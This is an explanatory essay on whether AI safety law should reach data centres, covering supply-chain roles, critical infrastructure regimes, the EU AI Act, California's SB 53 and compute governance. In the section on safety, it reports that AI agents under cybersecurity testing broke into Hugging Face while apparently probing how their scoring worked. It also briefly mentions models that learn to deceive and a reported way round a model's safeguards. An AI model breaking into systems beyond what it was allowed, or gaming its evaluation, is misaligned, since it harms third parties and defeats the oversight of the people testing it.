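# Whether AI safety regulation should extend from models and their uses to the data centres that run them

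## What AI regulation can attach to, and what critical infrastructure law does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Companies make these models and run them for users mostly in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with the power supply and cooling to run them. AI-specific laws have mostly applied to the companies that make models and the organisations that use them. As the models have grown more capable and the buildings larger, people have begun to disagree about whether AI rules should cover the data centres too.

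Four views recur in this debate. Some people think the law should bind developers and users, not data centres, because developers and users decide what a model can do and what it is for. Others think governments should regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power, since nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. Supporters of critical infrastructure status want the state to protect AI data centres as it protects power grids and waterworks. And some people want ministers to have the legal power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. A government could adopt several of these approaches at once. Much of the disagreement is about whether rules for a data centre can affect how the AI inside it behaves.

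### From the chip to the patient

A hospital group uses a hypothetical model, Tern, to sort patients' messages by urgency. Six companies may be involved in sorting each message, and each controls something different.

Tern runs on accelerators, which are chips made for AI work. A designer such as NVIDIA decides what the chip can do, and a manufacturer such as TSMC makes it. Neither has much control over what the buyer computes after the sale, so a duty on chip makers would mostly cover which customers may buy and what records the seller keeps of where the chips went. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the supply of AI chips is comparatively easy to monitor because production depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

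People in the field use "compute" for computing power and the chips that supply it, and they count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, say, on numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions. Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training job in total FLOP. Suppose Tern's developer trains it on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed out of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

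20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A law uses a compute threshold if it applies only above some such total. Speeds in FLOP per second need more care than they usually get, because they mean little without the number format. A chip processes more numbers each second when the numbers are shorter, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a shift in AI data centres from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit ones.

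The owner of the building that houses the chips may be a property company or an investor that controls the land, the structure and the lease, and knows little about the computing beyond how much electricity the tenant wants. The industry measures these buildings by IT load, the electrical power in megawatts that the site can supply to its computers. Tern's 20,000 chips would need an IT load of 30 megawatts if each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it. Jabbour's World Economic Forum essay *When data centres become targets* cites an average US development cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, which would put Tern's site at about $350 million. A legislature could require the owner to register the site, build it to a physical standard or disclose its tenants.

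The data centre operator manages the building's power, cooling and physical security from day to day, and sometimes the computers as well. In a colocation site, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains, the operator hosts equipment for several clients. It can cut the power to a client's machines even if it has no password to any of them. Guo and Tomlinson make the same division between building and computers, covering the computing environment and leaving the perimeter, the building and the control systems for power and cooling to separate work. Suitable duties for an operator are to provide backup power, secure the site, report failures and possibly disconnect a client when ordered to.

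A cloud provider rents out computing power from data centres it owns or leases. Nearly all AI deployments depend on products from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and it can suspend the account. It can also move work between buildings, within limits. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. According to Jabbour, an Emirati insurance platform then worked with Amazon to move its computing abroad, but needed regulators' approval because local rules keep insurance data in the country. Lawmakers could require a cloud provider to check its customers' identities, to report unusually large rentals, or to stop serving a customer on a regulator's instruction.

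Tern's developer is the company that trains it. To train a model, software feeds it a large amount of data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the model's numbers slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. The developer chooses the data, the tests and the safeguards, and decides who may use the result, so it is the natural party to make responsible for testing a model before release, guarding the weights and reporting dangerous behaviour. If it publishes the weights, as developers of open models do, it loses most of its control over later copies. The hospital group could then run Tern on its own machines, without a cloud provider.

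The hospital group is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in a product or service. Each time Tern sorts a message, a computer somewhere performs inference, meaning it runs a finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. The hospital group decides whether a nurse reads the message before anyone acts on Tern's ranking, so a duty to keep that review would fall on the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Yet they adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs.

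One company can fill several of these roles, since a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing and develops models, so a rule requiring cloud providers to vet their customers would require Google to vet itself for its own models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Starting from 36 large model providers, they found a network with loops, where one firm can be both another's supplier and its customer. Their map leaves out undisclosed deals.

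Legislators have begun to divide responsibility along the AI supply chain. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that model providers usually have more expertise and money, while system providers and deployers know the setting better. Under the same Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that liability for a failure in one layer can fall on whoever controls that layer. On that principle, a data centre operator is responsible for power, physical security and continuity of service. It would be responsible for what Tern tells a patient only if the law first gave it some way to see or stop the model's work, and a colocation operator today may have no way to intervene except by cutting the power.

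### Training sites and serving sites

Training and inference use similar hardware in different ways. In training, thousands of accelerators work on one job. Guo and Tomlinson describe them constantly exchanging intermediate results over very fast networks, reading data in large batches and saving frequent snapshots of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. At this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can cause further failures that halt a run of several weeks.

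A site that serves users handles many small requests at once. It has to reload the model's weights into fast memory for each piece of an answer, so it depends more on memory than training does. It also has to accept requests from outside, and Guo and Tomlinson place an AI gateway at this entry point to route them to the right servers. The gateway can also limit the rate of requests, filter content, and log what users asked and what the model replied. Whoever runs the gateway is therefore most likely to have evidence of misuse, and that may not be the company that runs the building.

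Training and serving outages also affect different people. When a training site fails, the developer loses time and money, but when a serving site fails and no other takes over, the hospital's messages go unsorted. Jabbour bases his case for critical infrastructure status largely on serving outages, which he argues start to resemble power cuts once payments, logistics and hospitals rely on inference. He cites a McKinsey estimate that inference will take up more than half of all AI computing by 2030. Still, one building can do both kinds of work, and both leave model weights worth stealing on the premises, either as training checkpoints or as the serving copy.

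### Safety, security and resilience

These words describe different failures, though politicians and companies often use them interchangeably. A measure against one failure may do nothing about the others.

AI safety means preventing harm caused by AI systems, whether through misuse or through their own behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. California has sued OpenAI, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of whether laws made for humans can deal with AI agents' actions after the fact.

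Security means protecting a system from people or programs that would steal, alter or disrupt it. The standard AI example is theft of a model's weights, which can happen even if the model behaves well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, describes weights in *The Invisible Backbone* as costing billions of dollars to develop. A thief could use them directly or to build a competing model.

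Resilience is the ability of a service to keep running, or to recover, after a failure or an attack. In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave, with no intruder or AI fault involved. According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026), most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology.

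Specialists disagree about what "safety" should cover. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would reserve the word for unintended harm and put deliberate attacks under "security". They note that the International AI Safety Report uses a broader sense that includes malicious use. The broader sense fits the regulatory debate better, since a legislator worried about a model that helps to make a weapon will want the risk addressed whichever term applies. But they have a good reason to separate the terms, because the two problems need different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals when noise has garbled the message, but it is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Defending against the forger requires cryptography and a secret key.

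The same mismatch arises in a data centre. A fence and a backup generator may be excellent for security and resilience, but the generator would also keep a misbehaving model running through a power cut.

### What a critical infrastructure regime does

Critical infrastructure law is based on the fact that a private company's failure can harm the public. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing. Carmakers paused production. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) uses the episode to explain why governments take an interest in risks that a company would otherwise weigh for itself.

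The American definition of critical infrastructure, in 42 U.S.C. 5195c, dates from 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, its public health or safety, or any combination of these. A data centre could plainly meet this definition, but the definition covers only the harm that would follow if the data centre stopped working, not harm it might do while working perfectly.

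A regime built on such a definition generally has five functions, though few countries apply all of them to every sector.

The state has to identify what is vital, which is difficult. The US Department of Homeland Security had 160 key assets in its national database in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, when the list included petting zoos and water parks. By May 2021 a separate priority list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top category, and officials and companies told government auditors that it was of little use. Partly because of these problems, American policy has moved towards naming functions that must continue, such as supplying electricity, and identifying what each depends on. The choice of method would matter for AI, because regulators listing assets would pick out particular data centres, while regulators analysing functions would check whether another site could take over Tern's work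 within the hour.

A second function of critical infrastructure law is to require minimum protections. In the United States, these requirements usually come from separate laws for particular industries, although people tend to assume they come with the critical infrastructure label. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces safety requirements at reactors. The Transportation Security Administration had authority over pipelines for years but relied on voluntary cooperation. It issued binding directives after a 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Requirements can also lapse while the label remains. Congress let a programme of anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants expire in July 2023, but chemicals remained a critical infrastructure sector.

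Incident reporting lets a government see an attack hitting many companies at once. A 2022 American law requires certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, but the government published its proposed rule only in April 2024 and was still arranging meetings for comments on it in February 2026. The American government's most visible role has been helping companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has offered them free vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and advice. It also coordinates 16 sectors, each with a federal "sector risk management agency" that helps it manage its risks.

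Powers to give operators orders are rarer. The US energy secretary can order electricity operators to take specified measures to protect the supply during a declared grid security emergency, which a cyberattack or a solar storm might cause. An order to switch off a data centre because the AI in it has become dangerous would use a similar legal power for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to shut a service down.

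Designation alone may impose no duties. The American section that contains the definition sets out a policy, establishes a centre to model infrastructure failures and authorises $20 million for it, but requires nothing of owners. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure after cyberattacks that appeared to come from the Russian government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019) explains that election offices gained priority for federal help and a formal place in information-sharing councils, but the department gained no power to regulate them. President Biden tried to strengthen the general system in 2024 with a memorandum (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2024) that made requiring and enforcing minimum security and resilience standards a primary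 federal responsibility. President Trump ordered a review of it the following year, and partnership with industry has remained largely voluntary.

Britain went through the same sequence with data centres themselves. In a ministerial statement in September 2024, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (UK Parliament, 2024), the government promised to improve its visibility of the industry and engage with it more closely. Eighteen months later, the government acknowledged that data centres still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. A bill to create some was in its last parliamentary stages in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

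Singapore is imposing binding duties on data centres. Under a bill that its parliament passed in October 2026, about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its Singapore turnover, as The Straits Times reported in *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Licence holders must prepare for fire, flood, power cuts and misconfigured systems. They must also meet energy-efficiency requirements, which belong to another branch of policy. Rules on energy, water and planning have their own aims, such as fair electricity bills and the protection of neighbours, even when they apply to the same buildings. Britain's Data Centre Covenant, an October 2026 policy that offers some sites help with grid connections, sets five tests, none of which concerns what the AI does. According to Legal 500's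 *Power For A Promise* (2026), four of them concern energy costs, local communities, the environment and jobs, and the fifth concerns security.

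## The view that rules should bind developers and uses, not data centres

People who want AI rules to bind only developers and users argue that a data centre is general-purpose equipment, and that the harm an AI model does depends on what the model can do and what people use it for. The accelerators that run Tern could be forecasting the weather next month, and the building's owner might never notice the change. The developer knows most about the model's abilities and can also find out how customers use it. A rule for the building would burden every tenant, including those running payroll, and inspecting the building would not reveal whether Tern puts heart attack patients at the bottom of the queue.

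The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the argument for regulating developers and uses rather than data centres. The failure occurred in OpenAI's own test of its agents, and thicker walls or better generators would have made no difference. But the attack weakens the case for regulating only uses, because no customer was involved.

### Rules triggered by a model, a use or a company

A law's trigger is the fact that brings someone under it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare triggers based on the model, the use and the company. They favour triggers based on the company for the most advanced systems.

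Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a rule triggered by a model's properties is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Newer training methods are making compute a poorer guide to capability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise objections that would apply even to a perfect threshold. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so someone would have to decide which version counts as new. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur or let a foreign government steal a training method. It might also have a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model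 that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

A legislature could instead apply the law to models with a specific dangerous capability, such as a tendency to deceive. Developers would then have a reason not to look for it, since finding it would bring them under the law.

One example of regulation triggered by use is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also come too late for some risks. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, a hospital group that uses it has little chance of finding out and may itself be deceived.

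This argument concerns frontier models, the most capable of the day. It does little to weaken the case for use rules that cover Tern's ordinary mistakes, and Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrower systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, from their proposal. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating AI applications is broadly feasible and already under way, but that regulating frontier development is much harder, partly because governments would struggle to verify what developers are doing.

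A company trigger applies rules to developers based on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if internal processes fail, whereas a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. American law regulates many financial firms as firms for that reason. Developers might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that with so few companies at the frontier the split would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies.

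A proposal on Lawfare, an American legal publication, would also regulate companies. All frontier developers would have to follow a self-regulatory organisation's rules, which would have the force of law. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

A spending trigger would never apply to a pure colocation firm, however many models it housed, because such a firm does no AI research. But it could still lead to regulation of data centres that developers own. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options, without endorsing any, and the strict end of that range is nuclear-style regulation, with licences for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. If a developer owned its data centres, these rules would in effect regulate them too.

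### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, both models and their uses can trigger obligations. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act applies to companies that place models or systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their unusual capabilities could cause harm across society. Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's copy of the relevant chapter, includes recitals, which explain the law's purposes. Their examples of systemic risk include models that copy themselves or interfere with critical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption applies to Tern, which was trained with 7 × 10²⁵.

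Under Article 55, Tern's developer would have to test the model, including by attacking it. It would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

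Some duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, which may happen during training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service may count as having placed the model on the market, even if no customer uses it. The Act has an exemption for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. A developer in Paris that used Tern to do its own accounts would therefore probably have the full duties. It is much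 less clear that the Act covers a developer in California that keeps a model on its own premises for its own research, which may be the more worrying case.

The Act's use rules apply to "high-risk" purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. If sorting patients' messages counts as emergency triage, the December 2027 date applies to the hospital group. If Tern is already sorting messages by then, the duties won't apply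 to the group until the system's design changes significantly. If the group is a public authority, however, it has until August 2030 to comply.

The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, and a recital mentions fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The high-risk rules can therefore apply to an AI system that monitors a data centre for fire, but they do not regulate the data centres that run AI systems.

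Developers must also document the computing resources they used to create a model. Le Goff (2025) objects in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that this requirement largely leaves out the energy that inference consumes.

### When the developer rents the building

Article 55(1)(d) is the clearest example of a developer's duty that extends to a data centre. It requires developers to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for a model with systemic risk and for "the physical infrastructure of the model" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act does not define that phrase, but a recital suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, including through physical and digital access controls.

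The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance, commits its signatories to protecting a model and its infrastructure throughout the model's life, which covers the training site as well as the places that later serve users. The suggested measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and letting only necessary staff into data centres. The commitment does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal them.

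If Tern's developer owns its data centre, it can hire the guards and vet the technicians itself. If it rents, the landlord controls physical access, but the developer keeps the legal duty, and Article 55 creates no matching duty for the landlord. The AI Act often refers to "operators", but it defines them as providers, deployers, importers and similar businesses, so running a data centre does not make a company an operator under the Act. If a landlord's contractor takes a disk containing Tern's weights, the Commission can ask the developer why its protection was inadequate, and can fine it, but has no claim against the landlord under Article 55.

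Article 55(1)(d) also covers fewer failures than the phrase "physical infrastructure" suggests. The recital addresses theft, leaks, unauthorised access and cyberattacks. An ordinary power cut that left the hospital without Tern for a day would probably not breach the duty. The duty also applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, so two identical halls in one building could have different legal positions because of what their tenants had trained.

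### California and New York

California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue is included, which makes the duties harder to avoid by splitting up a company. Tern is below the compute threshold, but would exceed it if its developer trained it on the same chips for another 45 days.

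These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights, and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that never releases its best model still has to send these summaries, so SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about unreleased models.

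SB 53 reaches data centres only through the weights stored in them. A developer must describe how it secures those weights, but the law sets no standard for the data centres themselves. Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model from a data centre without harming anyone, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft itself.

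New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The EU and California rules overlap enough that METR (2025) produced an annotated safety framework that shows whether individual passages trace to the EU code, to SB 53, or to neither.

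By the summer of 2026, three states had enacted laws requiring such frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair criticism of SB 53, which requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The EU's Article 55 is stronger as written, since it requires developers to reduce systemic risks and secure their models adequately, and a regulator can dispute whether they have.

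### How Washington withdrew two models

The American federal government's main experiment in frontier regulation in 2026 began as a voluntary scheme. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a category of "covered frontier models" based on how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

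This is the kind of capability trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of. The government does the classified testing, so a developer gains less by not looking for dangerous capabilities. But developers can stay out of the scheme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. The same briefing describes a companion memorandum of 5 June that directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data centre security, which could include sharing information and giving technical support.

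Ten days after the order, on the afternoon of 12 June, the government compelled Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the directive under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

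The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the shutdown to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration Anthropic had seen found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

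Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days. To get the controls lifted, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics, had already called the scheme a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

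The administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary scheme in early August and declined to publish it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered and who had seen it. In his August article for the Center for American Progress, he says an administration could abuse such secrecy, for example by granting one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger one. She notes that export rules on encryption gave the key lengths they covered while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

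The episode is good evidence that a government can act quickly through a developer. The order removed two models from public use in one evening without any action against a data centre, and the evidence that alarmed officials came from people testing the model. But this depended on Anthropic controlling access to both models and obeying the order. If outsiders had already had the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped them from running the models. Export controls were also an awkward tool. The Atlantic Council points out that they normally restrict defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off a whole class of users from a general-purpose service.

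### What a contract can pass down

The main objection to regulating only developers and users is that it leaves data centres and their operators to private contract. Defenders reply that a contract can pass the developer's duties on to the operator. A developer with duties under Article 55 can require the operator to vet staff, keep entry logs, report break-ins within hours and admit auditors. It has good reason to do so because it will have to pay the fine.

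European data protection law already works partly in this way. A company that hands personal data to a cloud provider must have a contract that obliges the provider to keep the data secure and submit to audits. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the AI Act similarly requires the system's provider and its suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. A cloud provider might well count as a supplier of services, although the Act does not settle the point. The rule takes effect with the other high-risk duties, from December 2027. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, has no equivalent, so developers of those models have to negotiate such terms themselves.

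A developer that leases an entire site for many years can probably get the terms it wants. Tern's developer, which rents 30 megawatts from a much larger cloud provider, may have to accept the standard ones. The cloud provider may lease the building from an investor that employs a security company, in which case the duty has to be written into three contracts to reach the guards. If a guard lets in a thief who steals the model, any damages for breach of contract go to the developer, even though the thief may use the model to attack other people.

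Contracts are least useful when the developer is at fault, because few developers will volunteer for a clause that requires the data centre operator to report them. Suppose a technician at the operator learns that a developer has switched off the monitoring it promised in its safety framework. The developer is the operator's customer, their contract probably has a confidentiality clause, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires the operator to tell anyone.

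European data protection law suggests a way to deal with this. It relies partly on contracts, but it also gives cloud providers security duties of their own, which regulators can enforce directly. A contract with a powerful tenant may be enough to prevent theft, because the developer and the public mostly want the same thing. But to learn what a developer would rather hide, a government needs someone else to have a duty to report it, and the companies that supply the developer's computing power are obvious candidates.

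## The view that data centres are a point from which to govern AI

A developer that breaks the rules controls most of the evidence, but the companies that sell or rent it chips have their own records. Supporters of compute governance, which means regulating AI through computing power, want these suppliers to share what they know with governments and, in serious cases, to stop serving the developer.

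Two papers from early 2024 set out the case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than the other things a developer needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers could do for a regulator, and presents this as an addition to rules for developers.

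### From scarce chips to duties on suppliers

The argument starts from the claim that leading models need enormous amounts of compute. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 10,000 times as much to train GPT-4, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Developers have to plan the compute in advance, but they often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator that wants to act early can therefore use compute as a rough substitute for capability, although a large training run is not dangerous in itself.

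Compute is also easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect other users. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need so much electricity.

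Few companies make these chips. Belfield notes that each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator. Its lead has since narrowed somewhat. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that NVIDIA's share of leading developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. But manufacturing is still very concentrated, so a government can track new chips even if more companies design them.

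Supporters focus on training because control becomes much harder afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a thief copied Tern's weights, regulators would have little chance of finding every machine that could use them. Sastry and colleagues add that a model could cause serious harm inside the developer's company before any customer had access to it.

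If these claims are right, a government that watches the largest chip buyers and cloud customers has a good chance of noticing a frontier training run that its developer wants to hide. It would still have to find out whether the model was dangerous, because a supplier's records show how much computing a customer did, and two runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities.

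Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. They have. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. Three years later, an equally capable one would need:

at 3 times a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

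at 60 times a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 60³ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Even at the slow rate, the later model's training compute would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At the fast rate, it would fall below GPT-2's, which is hard to believe, but the range is so wide that no one can say with much confidence where a threshold should be in three years.

Developers can also improve a model's performance without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, including fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model and typically takes less than 1% of the compute of its original training. Another is to let the model compute for longer before it answers. A regulator might respond by monitoring inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that customers with heavy inference needs may have to use the cloud, where providers could check who they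 are. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that any rule that identifies capable models by their inference compute will become outdated in the same way as a training threshold.

Barnett still thinks compute is the right place to intervene, because a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. But he says governments would have to move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, ban training above a threshold and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. This is much more demanding than the regime in the 2024 papers, which presented compute governance as a light burden on a handful of companies. If algorithms keep improving, governments will not be able to keep that burden light and still regulate effectively.

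### What a supplier would have to learn and do

The simplest duty is to register large clusters. The owner adds up the speeds of its connected chips, checks how fast the network between them is, and tells the government where the cluster is and how much computing it can do. The network matters because chips that exchange results slowly are much less useful for training. Officials could not learn from the register what anyone is computing, but they would know which companies to ask. They could check the register against one of chip sales, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, to find owners who had left something out.

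To report large training runs, a cloud provider first has to estimate how much compute each big customer has used. Heim and colleagues show that it can make a rough estimate from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours rented and the share of that speed that customers typically achieve. The result is roughly an upper limit on the size of any single training run, since the customer may have divided its time among several smaller jobs. If the estimate is below the legal threshold, the provider can ignore the customer. Otherwise it asks what the customer was doing, or reports the usage to the regulator.

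A customer could evade this by splitting a run between providers. If Tern's developer trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model half on one cloud and half on another, each provider would see 5 × 10²⁵ and neither would report it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using enough chips to cross the threshold within a few months would stand out even if it left early. The providers would also need a way to compare records without revealing their customers' business to one another.

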